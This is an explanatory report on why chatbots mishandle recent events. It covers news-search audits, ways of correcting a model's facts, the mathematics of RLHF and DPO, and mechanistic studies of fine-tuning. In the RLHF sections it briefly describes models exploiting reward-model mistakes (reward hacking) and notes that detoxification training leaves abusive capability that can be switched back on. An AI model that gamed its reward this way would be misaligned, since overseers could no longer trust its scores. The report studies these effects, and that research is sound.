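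Developers can reduce a model's denials of recent events by putting facts into its instructions. In June 2026, US export controls led Anthropic to suspend access to two of its models for almost three weeks. Anthropic now describes the suspension in Claude's instructions, explains that it happened after the training data ended, and tells the model to confirm it. This helps only with events that the company has thought to include.

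### The Stanford audit of February 2026

It takes many cases to show how often search fails. Suzgun and colleagues, most of them at Stanford University, tested six chatbots every day from 9 to 22 February 2026 with web search switched on. Each day they took articles from six BBC News services and had Gemini 3 Flash write 25 multiple-choice questions for each service, in the language of the articles. Each question had five options and asked for a detail such as a figure, a place or the source of a quotation. The test produced 2,100 questions and 12,600 answers.

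For a second test, the researchers changed a detail in questions based on the US and Canada service to give them a false premise. In one, they asked what share of the policies in Project 2025, a conservative plan for government, the White House had begun or completed "according to the Heritage Foundation". The BBC had reported a figure of 53 percent but attributed it to the Center for Progressive Reform. These questions had a sixth option, "Insufficient information to answer", and models got credit for choosing it.

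The table gives the results in percent. The last column is the share of false premises that a model pointed out or corrected in its reasoning.

| Chatbot | Correct, same-day news | Correct, false premise | False premise flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 95.6 | Not tested | Not tested |
| Grok 4 | 95.0 | 70 | 59 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 93.7 | 55 | 80 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 90.4 | 46 | 78 |
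| GPT-5 | 85.0 | 19 | 36 |
| GPT-4o mini | 69.0 | Not tested | Not tested |

Without search, the models answered 51 to 61 percent of the US and Canada questions correctly, well above the 20 percent that random guessing would give. Much same-day news concerns familiar people and long-running stories, so a model can often pick the most likely option. With search, the models answered 89 to 97 percent correctly.

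Most of the 1,497 errors arose before the model had a suitable page to read. In 38.8 percent of them, the search found nothing relevant enough. In another 32.7 percent, the model answered from a different source on the same topic, with different details. The model misread the right page in 3.3 percent. Three language models sorted the errors into these categories and all agreed on only 54.5 percent of them, so the exact shares are uncertain, but the two search-related groups are far larger than the rest.

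Accuracy was lowest in Hindi for every chatbot. It averaged 79.3 percent, compared with 88.9 to 91.3 percent for the other five services. The models wrote fluent Hindi, but their searches often led to English pages. English Wikipedia was the most-cited site for Hindi questions. Stanford HAI's *Reading Today’s Headlines Through AI* (2026), a summary of the audit, describes a question about the share of the world's merchant sailors who are Indian. BBC Hindi gave 7 percent, but a model answered 10 percent after finding an English industry site that gave 10 to 12 percent.

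That answer counts as an error because it does not match the article, even though another source supports it. Suzgun and colleagues acknowledge that such answers can be defensible as general knowledge. The audit therefore measures whether a chatbot finds the details in a particular report, a stricter test than whether its answer is reasonable. Part of the Hindi gap also arises because BBC Hindi carried more local, transport and education stories, and models did worse on these in every language. All the searches ran from servers in the United States, which may have favoured English pages.

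The false premises lowered accuracy far more. The four chatbots in that test had scored between 88 and 96 percent on unaltered questions from the same service, but GPT-5 fell to 19 percent, close to the 17 percent expected from guessing. Pointing out a false premise and choosing the right option were partly separate skills. Claude flagged 78 percent of the premises but chose a wrong option in more than half of the cases. Grok flagged fewer but scored higher, because its searches often turned up the correct facts.

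This result rests on only 100 English questions per chatbot, designed to mislead by changing one small detail. Suzgun and colleagues call this a suggestive test of robustness, not a measure of how chatbots perform in ordinary use.

The high scores also need to be read with caution. On one day in April, the team asked the same questions with and without the multiple-choice options, and accuracy fell from 87 to about 71 percent when the models had to write their own answers. The BBC is prominent on the web, so less well-known outlets would probably be harder to find. However, the BBC's restrictions on copying put some companies at a disadvantage. The team had no time to give the questions to human readers for comparison. Gemini 3 Flash wrote the questions as well as answering them, and its lead over Grok 4 is too small to mean much. The figures describe products as they were in February 2026,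 and companies often change both their models and their search systems.

### Full Fact's and NPR's tests of false claims

Two news tests from 2026 seem to contradict each other. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, found 39 major errors in five months and concluded that chatbots are not a dependable way to check claims. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) found that chatbots correctly debunked false stories about three-quarters of the time, a result it called surprisingly good.

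Full Fact began its test in February. Whenever its reporters were about to publish a fact check, they asked three Gemini models, Grok and ChatGPT a neutral question about the claim. Many of the claims were about pictures and videos. Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini 2.5 Pro all treated a fake image of a broken window on a Ryanair flight as real, and Grok misidentified a fire near Glasgow Central Station as an Iranian missile attack on Tel Aviv.

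NPR worked with NewsGuard to test six popular chatbots, all with web access, on 15 false stories that Russia, China or Iran had spread since December 2025. For each story they wrote a neutral question and a leading one that assumed the story was true, such as why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery that Russia had in fact shelled. NewsGuard put the 30 questions to the chatbots in mid-July. All six rejected the premise about the monastery. NPR counted an answer as a success only if it was accurate from start to finish. Meta AI failed on one question because it presented a false story as reporting by the French magazine *Le Point* and mentioned its doubts only in the sixth paragraph.

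The tests differ most in timing. Full Fact asked its questions just before its own article appeared, when a search might find little except the false claim. The stories NPR asked about had been circulating for up to seven months, so other outlets had time to refute many of them. Morgan Wack, a researcher at the University of Zurich whom NPR interviewed, has found that AI tools give more inaccurate information when questionable sources are plentiful and reliable ones are scarce. Full Fact's follow-up supports this. After it published its fact checks, all the models that had been wrong about the Ryanair picture answered correctly, and Grok and one Gemini model used its articles to correct other answers. But two Gemini models still described a fake image of Earth from the Artemis II Moon mission as real.

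The material also differed. A chatbot can look up whether Ukraine bombed a monastery, but it may find no text about where a clip was filmed. Full Fact also used the models through the interface for software developers, often giving them links to social media posts instead of the image files. OpenAI objected that this was not the ordinary ChatGPT experience. Google objected that the Gemini models were out of date. It also reported that its website consistently debunked the same claims when it tried them later, but the fact checks were online by then.

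The headline figures also measure different things. Full Fact's 39 is a count of errors, which can't be turned into a failure rate without the number of answers. NPR's three-quarters is a rate, but it comes from only 30 questions, which Google called rare and unlike normal use. Another NewsGuard test, described in *As Chinese AI Models Gain Popularity in the West* (Lin and Blachez, 2026), came close to NPR's result, with ten Western chatbots failing to debunk pro-China false claims 24 percent of the time.

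NPR's result is also compatible with GPT-5's 19 percent in the Stanford audit, although both tests used false premises. A search for the monastery bombing turns up articles about that falsehood. But no one had written an article denying that the Heritage Foundation was the source of the 53 percent figure, and a search for the question would find a real report containing the right number.

NPR also compared chatbots with ordinary search engines, counting a failure only when nothing challenged the false story. Chatbots failed less often than the first page of search results. The AI summaries above those results failed more often, and Microsoft Bing's did worst. A user checking a rumour may therefore do better with a chatbot than with one of those summaries, if the chatbot searches the web and someone has already published the facts.

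In one of Full Fact's retests, Grok replaced one error with another. It had correctly answered that Keir Starmer, then Britain's prime minister, had not banned Zohran Mamdani from the country, but it attributed an invented remark to Mamdani. After Full Fact published its article, Grok withdrew the remark but claimed that Mamdani was not the mayor of New York. Full Fact did not establish the cause, but a model trained before Mamdani's election in November 2025 would tend to give that answer.

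## What a correction from human feedback does to a model

A developer who wants to stop a chatbot like Grok from denying that Mamdani is the mayor of New York can change either the text given to the model or the model's weights. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) changes the weights, but it mainly makes some of the answers a model can already give more likely. It therefore does little to add a fact that the weights do not contain.

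### Where a developer can make a correction

The quickest correction bypasses the model. A filter checks the user's message or the model's answer, and when it detects a known problem, the product shows a reply a person wrote in advance. Modern chat products run such filters for safety, according to Lambert. A fixed notice can also appear beside the answer. Anthropic's *election safeguards update* mentions a banner that directs Claude's users to TurboVote, a nonpartisan voter resource. The wording of a fixed reply does not depend on the model, but the reply appears only when the filter detects the question. A filter written for "Who is the mayor of New York?" may miss "Who took over from Eric Adams?"

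A developer can also put the right answer in the system prompt, the instructions that precede every conversation. Anthropic's *System Prompts* explains that the company periodically revises the prompt for Claude's website and mobile apps, but the revisions do not apply to the interface through which other companies build Claude into their products. A correction in the system prompt can also go out of date, so the notice about the suspension of two Claude models in June 2026, which Willison reproduces, includes an instruction to look for newer information whenever Claude can search.

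Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and RLHF both change the weights, so they affect every product that uses the new version. Editing a single fact in the weights is more targeted. A common method treats part of one layer as a lookup table, in which the numbers that represent "the mayor of New York" retrieve those that represent "Eric Adams". It then calculates a small change to the weights so that the same input retrieves "Zohran Mamdani". This takes little computing, but Thede and colleagues found that such methods worked poorly on the thousands of facts that change in a real database.

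Retraining means building a new base model from newer text, in which Mamdani appears as mayor on many thousands of pages. It costs far more than the other options.

| Correction | Time until users see it | Reach | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter or fixed reply | Minutes to hours | Questions the filter recognises, in one product | Misses other wordings and may catch harmless questions |
| System prompt | Hours | Every conversation in one product | Has room for few facts, and the model may not follow it |
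| SFT | Days to weeks | Every product that uses the new weights | May teach a sentence without its consequences, and may damage other knowledge |
| RLHF | Days to weeks | Every product that uses the new weights, often across many kinds of question | Mostly favours answers the model already gives |
| Editing a fact | Minutes, plus testing | One fact, in every product that uses the new weights | Works poorly for large numbers of facts |
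| Retraining | Months | Everything the new text covers | Very expensive, and already behind the news at release |

The times are approximate, and much of the variation comes from testing. Cursor gets newly trained weights to its users in about five hours, but its model is used for a narrow task.

### How a reward model learns from comparisons

RLHF usually begins with comparisons because people find it easier to say which of two answers is better than to give each one a score, as Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) note in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*. The reward model turns these comparisons into scores. Developers usually make it from a copy of the chat model, adding a small layer that outputs a single number, r(x, y), for an answer y to a prompt x. The standard formula, named after the statisticians Bradley and Terry, connects the scores to the probability that a person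 prefers answer y₁ to answer y₂:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2))}}$$

Training adjusts the reward model to make the choices that people actually made more probable. For each pair, the loss is

$$L = -\log \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r))}}$$

where y_c is the answer the person chose and y_r the one they rejected. If both have the same score, the predicted probability is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. If the chosen answer scores 2 points higher, the probability is 0.88 and the loss falls to 0.13. Only the difference counts, so adding 10 to every score would change nothing.

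InstructGPT's contractors ranked between four and nine answers to each prompt, so each ranking gave between 6 and 36 pairs of answers. Pairs from the same prompt are very similar, and shuffling them among pairs from other prompts made the reward model overfit. OpenAI's team therefore grouped each prompt's pairs together in training.

The formula assumes that every answer has one underlying quality, so it cannot represent a group of people who prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. It also measures what people prefer, which may differ from what is true. A rater who has not heard about an election may well choose a confident outdated answer over an admission of uncertainty. The reward model has the same weakness if it starts as a copy of a chat model with an old cutoff, since its only information about the election comes from the raters' choices.

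### The objective and its solution

With a reward model in place, the developer trains the chat model to produce answers with high scores. Doing only this would be risky, because the model could find answers that exploit the reward model's mistakes. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook treatment, gives this as the reason for adding a penalty for moving away from the starting model, which is usually the model after SFT. For a single prompt, the objective is

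$$\max_{\pi}\; \sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\, r(x,y) \;-\; \beta \sum_y \pi(y \mid x) \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

Here π_ref(y | x) is the probability that the starting model gives to answer y, and π(y | x) is the probability after training. The first sum is the average reward. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the new probabilities are from the old ones and is zero if they are identical. The developer chooses β, and a larger β keeps the trained model closer to the starting model.

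The objective has an exact solution:

$$\pi^{*}(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

So the new probability of an answer is proportional to its old probability multiplied by exp(reward/β). Dividing by Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Lambert derives the solution by substituting log π* = log π_ref + r/β − log Z(x) into the objective, which then becomes β log Z(x) − β KL(π‖π*). The first term does not depend on π. The KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two sets of probabilities match, so the best choice is π = π*.

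*Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) interprets the result as a form of Bayes' rule, with the starting model's probabilities as the prior belief and the reward as the evidence. An answer that starts out very unlikely needs a very large reward to become likely.

### A worked example

Suppose a model trained on text up to late 2025 is asked, "Which province or city is Thu Dau Mot in?" Vietnam's 2025 reform moved Thu Dau Mot from Binh Duong province into Ho Chi Minh City. The model has read about the reform but usually gives the older answer, as many models did in the Vietnamese test. In this invented example, the outdated answer has a probability of 0.90, the right one 0.02 and "I am not sure" 0.08, and their rewards are −1, +1 and +0.5. By the comparison formula, people would choose the right answer over the outdated one 88 percent of the time, and over "I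 am not sure" 62 percent of the time.

With β = 0.5, the outdated answer's probability is multiplied by exp(−2) ≈ 0.135, the right answer's by exp(2) ≈ 7.39, and that of "I am not sure" by exp(1) ≈ 2.72. The products are 0.122, 0.148 and 0.217. Dividing each by their sum, 0.487, gives the new probabilities.

| Answer | Starting probability | Reward | After training, β = 0.5 | After training, β = 0.25 |
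|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binh Duong (outdated) | 0.90 | −1 | 0.25 | 0.01 |
| Ho Chi Minh City (right) | 0.02 | +1 | 0.30 | 0.64 |
| "I am not sure" | 0.08 | +0.5 | 0.45 | 0.35 |

At β = 0.5, the right answer is fifteen times more likely than it was, but one user in four would still get the old answer. The most common reply is "I am not sure". People like it less than the right answer, but it was four times as probable as the right answer to begin with.

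The penalty keeps training from producing a model that always gives the right answer. A model that always answered "Ho Chi Minh City" would get the full reward of 1 but also a penalty of 0.5 × ln(1/0.02), about 1.96, for a total of −0.96. This is worse than both the starting model's total of −0.84 and the total of −0.36 for the probabilities in the table.

Halving β makes the right answer the most likely one. In the ideal formula, running the training twice at β = 0.5 has the same effect, if the second round starts from the model produced by the first. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) points out that, in general, k rounds are equivalent to one round with β divided by k. In the paper's experiments, the two methods reached similar scores from the reward model, but repeating the training gave clearly better answers by the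 true measure of quality than lowering β did. The formula does not explain this difference.

### When the right answer is newer than the model

Now suppose we ask a model who is mayor of New York in December 2026. Its training text ended in 2024, so it doesn't include Zohran Mamdani's election win. The model's starting probabilities are 0.92 for Eric Adams, one in a million for Mamdani and 0.08 for "I am not sure", and the rewards are the same as before.

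| Answer | Starting probability | After training, β = 0.5 | After training, β = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eric Adams (outdated) | 0.92 | 0.36 | 0.03 |
| Zohran Mamdani (right) | 0.000001 | 0.00002 | 0.00009 |
| "I am not sure" | 0.08 | 0.64 | 0.97 |

The probability of the right answer stays near zero, even though that answer has the highest reward. Nearly all the probability taken from "Adams" goes to "I am not sure", so this kind of feedback teaches the model to be cautious but doesn't teach it the news.

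Wu and colleagues prove that if rewards lie between 0 and 1, the ideal solution cannot multiply or divide any answer's probability by more than exp(1/β). The rewards here span 2 points, so the limit is exp(2/β), which is about 55 at β = 0.5. An answer that starts at one in a million can reach at most 55 in a million, however people rate the alternatives. For Mamdani to become as likely as "I am not sure", β would have to fall to about 0.044. If the developer used a penalty this weak throughout training, the model would also be much freer to exploit the reward model's mistakes on other questions.

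RLHF adjusts the model using its own answers, so a name the model never writes does not affect the training. SFT does not have this limit, because a person supplies the answer. If the training data contain "Zohran Mamdani", a model that gives the name a probability of one in a million has a loss of −ln 0.000001, about 13.8, and training adjusts the model strongly to reduce it.

Caution can still be an improvement. A user who reads "I am not sure" is less likely to be misled than one who reads "Eric Adams", and a product with web search can look up the answer. But the model still cannot supply Mamdani's name from its weights, and training it on more comparisons of the same kind will not change that.

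### What happens in actual training

The formula gives the best possible probabilities for every answer. Actual training finds them by trial and error, from the few answers the model writes to each prompt. If the model wrote eight answers each time, a name with a probability of one in a million would come up about once in 125,000 passes over the question, so even the tiny increase in the table above would probably not occur in practice.

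In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) tested how much the starting probability matters. They used reinforcement learning to teach small models to produce a line from the film *Forrest Gump*. A model got a reward only if its text contained the exact line, with a deduction for rambling. In another version, they first used SFT on a mixture of film quotes, a fifth of which were the target line. The table shows how often each model produced the line, in percent.

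| Model | At the start | After reinforcement learning | After SFT | After SFT, then reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.00 | 0.00 | 42.8 | 100.0 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.31 | 0.71 | 7.96 | 92.5 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.48 | 10.0 | 14.0 | 98.7 |
| Qwen2-7B | 3.52 | 99.9 | 28.8 | 99.6 |

Qwen3-8B never produced the line by chance, so it never got a reward. A short round of SFT got it to produce the line, and reinforcement learning then made it do so almost every time. A developer could in principle do the same with a news event, using SFT to introduce the fact and RLHF to make the model state it more reliably. But repeating a fixed sentence is much easier than using a fact, so the experiment does not show that the model would draw the right conclusions from the news.

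Rewards for partial success can also get around the problem. When Clay and colleagues gave credit for text that came close to the target, Qwen3-1.7B reached nearly 50 percent. On one AIME mathematics problem, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct rose from 4 to 10 percent with a reward only for the right result, and to 92 percent with credit for correct intermediate steps. This is less useful for news, because a model can discover the steps of a mathematics problem one at a time, but nothing an old model knows leads step by step to the winner of a later election. A developer who can score how close an answer comes to "Zohran Mamdani" already knows the name and could put it directly in the SFT data.

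### Recovering facts that the model already has

*Beyond Reasoning* (Yang, Zang and colleagues, 2026) describes a case much like the Vietnamese example, in which the model can produce the right answer but seldom does. The team trained three models with 7 or 8 billion weights to answer short factual questions without reasoning first. An answer earned a reward of 1 if another language model judged it correct and 0 otherwise. The team removed test questions about any fact that appeared in the training questions, so the models could not score well by memorising answers during training.

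Accuracy on Natural Questions, a set of questions people had typed into Google, rose from 30 to 46 percent for Llama 3.1 8B, from 23 to 37 percent for OLMo 2 7B and from 21 to 34 percent for Qwen2.5 7B. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on the same training data changed accuracy by less than 3 points. SFT can teach a model a fact that appears in the data, but here it did little to improve the models' recall of other facts.

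To find out where the gains came from, the researchers drew 128 answers to each question from the models before the training. They then looked at the questions for which a model's most likely answer had been wrong. Training corrected only 6 to 13 percent of these errors when the right answer had not appeared in any of the samples, about 52 percent when it had appeared in 9 to 16 of them, and about 84 percent when it had appeared in 65 or more. This pattern fits the formula, in which an answer's new probability depends on its old one.

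Yang and colleagues conclude that the training gives models better access to facts they already hold and does not add new ones. As further evidence, they found that a model without this training, given 16 or 32 attempts at a question, often did as well as a trained model given one or two. With 256 attempts, the gap nearly closed.

Facts that never appeared in 128 samples could still be far more likely than one in a million, so they don't necessarily contradict the earlier example. An answer with a probability of 1 in 200 fails to appear in 128 samples about half the time. Such answers can come up during training, when the model attempts the same questions repeatedly. Questions whose correct answers never appeared in the 128 samples were the most useful for training. They made up about 18 percent of the training data, and a model trained on them alone achieved 83 percent of the gain from training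 on all the data.

The method failed on SimpleQA, where the models initially answered only 4 to 5 percent of questions correctly. It also achieved little when the reward required an exact match with the stored answer, because correct answers that were worded differently received no reward. Feedback can therefore correct many errors about older facts if the model sometimes gets them right and those answers are scored as correct.

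### Other gaps between the formula and practice

The formula treats each prompt separately, but all prompts share the same weights, so changing the answer about New York can change the answer about Boston, as in the toy model of the two mayors. The formula also treats an answer as a single unit. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* explains that in practice the training program usually applies the reward at the end of an answer and spreads the penalty over its tokens. If a paragraph contains one wrong name, a low score for the paragraph does not show which word caused it.

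Random feedback is another case where practice departs from the formula. If rewards are unrelated to the answers, every answer has the same average reward, so under the formula training should leave the model unchanged. When Clay and colleagues trained a fine-tuned version of Olmo 3 on random rewards, using 100 mathematics prompts, its score on school mathematics problems fell from 86 to about 32 percent, while its scores on general knowledge and following instructions dropped by only 2 or 3 points. With 10,000 varied prompts, all three abilities collapsed. Real raters are better than chance, but the result is a reason to be cautious about feedback on events that raters cannot check.

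A learned reward can also become a less reliable guide when training follows it too closely. In a 2022 Anthropic experiment that Lambert describes, researchers split a set of human comparisons in half, trained a separate reward model on each half, and then trained a language model to score well on one of them. After about 150,000 training samples, the language model's gains on that reward model no longer carried over to the other. The penalty in the objective limits this problem, but Lambert considers the problem impossible to eliminate because the reward is only an estimate of what people want.

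Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which the Olmo team used in place of a reward model, has a gap of its own. It starts from the same solution, rearranged to express the reward through probabilities:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^{*}(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The last term cancels in the comparison formula, so DPO can train the model directly by widening the gap between the log-ratios of the chosen and rejected answers. In the Vietnamese example, where β = 0.5, the log-ratios multiplied by β are about 1.36 for the right answer and −0.64 for the outdated one. The gap of 2 equals the difference between the two answers' rewards.

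However, the gap can widen even if the chosen answer becomes less likely. If the right answer fell from 0.02 to 0.01 and the outdated one from 0.90 to 0.01, the gap would still be 1.9. The remaining 98 percent of the probability would be on answers that nobody compared, perhaps including another wrong province. Lambert reports that DPO often lowers the probability of both answers, though researchers do not know how much this matters in practice.

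### Three tests of a durable fix

A right answer when a developer repeats the original question is very weak evidence that a correction is durable. At β = 0.5 in the Vietnamese example, the corrected model would pass this check 30 percent of the time and give the outdated answer 25 percent of the time. A correction is durable only if it also holds for reworded questions and for facts that follow from the corrected one, persists through later training, and causes no new errors. Each condition needs its own test, and published results on all of them are mixed.

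To test whether a correction carries over to new wordings and consequences, the developer asks questions that were not in the training data. Some rephrase the original question, translate it or place it in the middle of a long conversation. Others require the model to use the fact. A model that has learned that Mamdani is mayor of New York should also be able to answer "Uganda" when asked where the city's mayor was born. The developer has to ask several times, with web search and memory features turned off. If the correction is meant to be in the weights, the system prompt must not mention the fact either.

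The test of later training repeats these questions after the developer has trained the corrected model on something else, such as programming or another batch of facts. A useful measure is the share of the improvement that remains:

$$\text{retention} = \frac{a_{\text{later}} - a_{\text{before}}}{a_{\text{corrected}} - a_{\text{before}}}$$

Retention is the share of the accuracy gained from a correction that remains after later training. If a correction raises accuracy from 5 to 90 percent and later training lowers it to 30, retention is 25/85, or 29 percent. A notice in the system prompt does not depend on the weights in this way, but it stops working as soon as someone deletes it.

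To look for side effects, the developer compares the model before and after the correction on questions whose answers should stay the same. These should test closely related facts, such as who is mayor of Boston, as well as unrelated skills and whether the model still refuses dangerous requests. Each area should be scored separately, because gains in one area can hide losses in another when the scores are averaged. In the New York example, the training rewards "I am not sure", so the developer should check whether the model now also gives that reply to questions it used to answer correctly.

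## Whether a correction changes what a model knows or only what it says

Suppose a developer trains an old chatbot to name Zohran Mamdani as the mayor of New York. The training may have changed the model's stored information about the city, in which case the model should also answer related questions correctly, such as where the mayor was born. Or it may have attached a new answer to one kind of question and left the old fact in place. The model gives the same answer to the original question in both cases, so researchers have had to check which of a model's other answers change and examine its weights.

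### The superficial alignment hypothesis

*LIMA* proposes the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that post-training mostly selects a format for abilities the base model already has. To test it, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned a Meta base model with 65 billion weights on 1,000 prompts with answers, about 750,000 tokens in all, without reinforcement learning. Three-quarters of these examples came from websites such as Stack Exchange and wikiHow, and the researchers wrote most of the others.

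Crowd workers then compared the model's answers to 300 new prompts with those of other chatbots. They rated its answer equal to or better than GPT-4's in 43 percent of cases, and equal to or better than that of DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with human feedback, in 65 percent. It also did better than a version of the same base model trained on 52,000 examples. So in 2023 a small, careful set of examples was enough to make a fairly good assistant. But the workers were choosing the answer they preferred, and the experiment did not try to teach the model new facts, so it provides little evidence about whether post-training could do so.

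Part of the dispute comes from the vagueness of "superficial". *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* replaces the word with a measurement, the length of the shortest program that reaches a given score on a task:

$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_{P}\,\{\, \mathrm{len}(P) : \mathrm{score}_T(P_\theta) \ge \delta \,\}$$

Here T is the task, δ is the required score, and P_θ is a program P that can use a model with weights θ. The length of the program includes any training data, extra weights or prompt that it needs to adapt the model. The hypothesis is then that many hard tasks need only a short program once a pretrained model is available. In the paper's tests on mathematics, translation and following instructions, a program of 151 kilobytes was enough for strong results on some tasks. Getting the best scores from a base model typically took megabytes or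 gigabytes, and post-training made the program far shorter. Both sides can find support in these results, because pretraining makes the good scores possible and post-training makes them much easier to reach.

The measure is less useful for news, because a tiny correction can add a fact that the model did not have. The sentence "Zohran Mamdani is the mayor of New York" takes about 40 bytes, and a short program that adds it to the prompt would make almost any older model name the mayor correctly, even if its weights contain nothing about the election.

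### What post-training can add

Lambert agrees with part of the hypothesis. He compares a base model to the chassis of a racing car, since a team can make the car much faster over a season without replacing the chassis. When the Allen Institute released a second version of OLMoE, a small open model, it changed little except the post-training, and the average score on popular benchmarks rose from 35 to 48. But Lambert thinks *LIMA* drew too broad a conclusion from results that were largely about style. He expects the idea that post-training only draws out existing abilities to remain correct for light post-training, but not for the much heavier post-training used in the leading models.

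The critics' clearest example is the competition problem from Clay and colleagues, which a model learned to solve reliably only when the reward gave credit for intermediate steps. The reward covered five such steps. The trained model combined steps like these into valid solutions that differed from the one the researchers had written down, so it was doing more than repeating theirs. Still, this was a single problem, and the researchers already knew a correct solution.

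Qu (2026) suggests in *Primitives and Paths* that experiments on this question disagree because results depend on whether the base model ever produces a complete solution and whether it can carry out each step separately. In tests on three small models, some versions performed every step reliably but never produced a complete solution during training, and reinforcement learning failed to improve them. Reinforcement learning worked after a modest amount of supervised training on combined steps. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) adds that the answer depends on whether training extends the range of behaviour the model can reach, which the choice between supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning does not settle.

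If post-training mostly selects, different training runs on one base model should improve the same things. Duan (2026), in *What Will Post-Training Fix?*, tested this with 18 post-trained versions of two small base models, using mathematics problems that the base models solved less than about a tenth of the time. Largely the same problems improved across versions of the same base model, even when different groups made those versions with different methods. Duan estimates that a perfect predictor of the versions' average gains would reach a correlation of about 0.9. Between the two base models, however, gains on shared problems had a correlation of only 0.25. The problems that post-training fixes thus seem to depend heavily on the base model.

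It is much harder to predict which problems those are. How close the base model already was to solving a problem only partly predicts whether training fixes it. The base model's success rate, the probability it assigned to a correct solution and several similar measures together explained at most 30 percent of the predictable variation.

For plain facts, the evidence favours selection more strongly. Yang and colleagues improved recall by rewarding correct answers, and the improvement did not shrink in larger models. Qwen2.5 72B went from 34.6 to 49.6 percent on Natural Questions. *Reinforcement Learning Improves Traversal of Parametric Knowledge in LLMs* (2025) separates access to facts from the facts themselves, using prompts that give a model instructions for working through a hierarchy of knowledge but contain none of the facts. A model that does better with these prompts must be drawing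 on facts already in its weights.

### What changes inside the model

A model can produce a right answer by slightly adjusting the result of an old ability. Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) demonstrated this in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, using small models whose abilities they had chosen. One model could count how often a certain letter, say "a", appeared in a string. The researchers then fine-tuned it to count "b", using strings that always contained a fixed number more b's than a's. If the difference is two and a string contains three a's, the model can get the right answer, five, by counting the a's and adding two. This method gives wrong answers on strings where the difference is not two.

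Jain and colleagues found that fine-tuning often produced a thin addition of this kind, which they call a wrapper. Removing a few weights or neurons often restored the old behaviour. A simple classifier could also recover the old answer from the model's internal numbers while the model was giving the new one. They saw similar effects in a language model trained on children's stories. The counting experiment shows that a model can do well on the training examples while its underlying ability stays almost unchanged. Because the counting task had a built-in shortcut, the experiment cannot show how common wrappers are in large chat models.

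Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, found something similar in real language. They used DPO to make GPT-2 Medium, an early OpenAI model, less abusive, training it on 24,576 pairs of toxic and harmless continuations. On prompts chosen to provoke abuse, its toxicity score fell from 0.453 to 0.208. To see how, they looked at the feed-forward layers, whose output is a sum:

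$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = \sum_i m_i(x)\, v_i$$

Each v_i is a list of numbers stored in the weights that makes certain words more or less likely. The neuron's activation, m_i(x), depends on the input x and determines how strongly v_i affects the output. Some of these lists make swear words more likely. DPO barely changed them, but many tiny changes to other weights shifted the neurons' inputs and so lowered their activations. Lee and colleagues could make the model abusive again by switching these neurons back on. They concluded that the training had bypassed the model's ability to produce abusive text rather than removing it.

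A later paper that Lee co-wrote, *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (Yang, Sondej and colleagues, 2024), corrected part of this account. The researchers copied the activations of selected neurons from the trained model into the untrained one. In Llama 3.1 8B, DPO lowered the toxicity score from 0.496 to 0.241. Copying the activations of the 256 neurons most closely tied to toxicity lowered it only to 0.488, a drop 3 percent as large. Across four models, copying these activations reproduced 2.5 to 24 percent of DPO's effect. Most of the improvement came from small shifts spread over a very large number of neurons, including ones that push away from toxic words. The stored lists had again hardly changed, so the ability was probably still there, but no small group of neurons turns it on or off.

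Both experiments concern a style of writing, whereas *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) looks at facts. Du, Li and colleagues used pairs of statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" and "The city of Seattle is in France". They ran a model on the true statement and saved its internal numbers, then ran it on the false one and replaced the numbers at a single layer and word with the saved ones. If the model's judgement moved from false towards true, the numbers there carried part of the fact. They repeated this for every layer and word to map where the model handles such facts.

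Du and colleagues mapped where a base model and its chat version process familiar facts, and the two maps were almost identical. For Llama 3.1 8B, they correlated at 0.98 or more on all seven sets of statements, including facts taken from a fine-tuning dataset. The researchers also copied internal representations between the two models. Those from the base model nearly always worked in the chat model, but the reverse often failed, so post-training had kept the old representations usable and developed some new ones. The maps do not show what happens to a fact when a developer trains the model to contradict it.

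In this experiment, post-training changed the internal pattern for refusing harmful requests more than the pattern that separates true statements from false ones, which stayed much the same. Teaching a model to reply "I am not sure" about a recent election may be more like teaching it to refuse than teaching it a fact, though the experiment did not test this.

### Editing one fact with ROME or MEMIT

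General post-training does not aim at any particular fact. ROME, which Meng and colleagues introduced in 2022, is the original version of the lookup-table method for editing one fact. The table is a matrix W in a single layer: multiplying W by a list of numbers k, the key, gives another list v, the value, which later layers use. If k* is the key for "the mayor of New York", the software searches for a value v* that makes the model write "Zohran Mamdani", then changes W so that k* retrieves v*. In simplified form, the new matrix is

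$$W' = W + \frac{(v^{*} - W k^{*})\,{k^{*}}^{\top}}{{k^{*}}^{\top} k^{*}}$$

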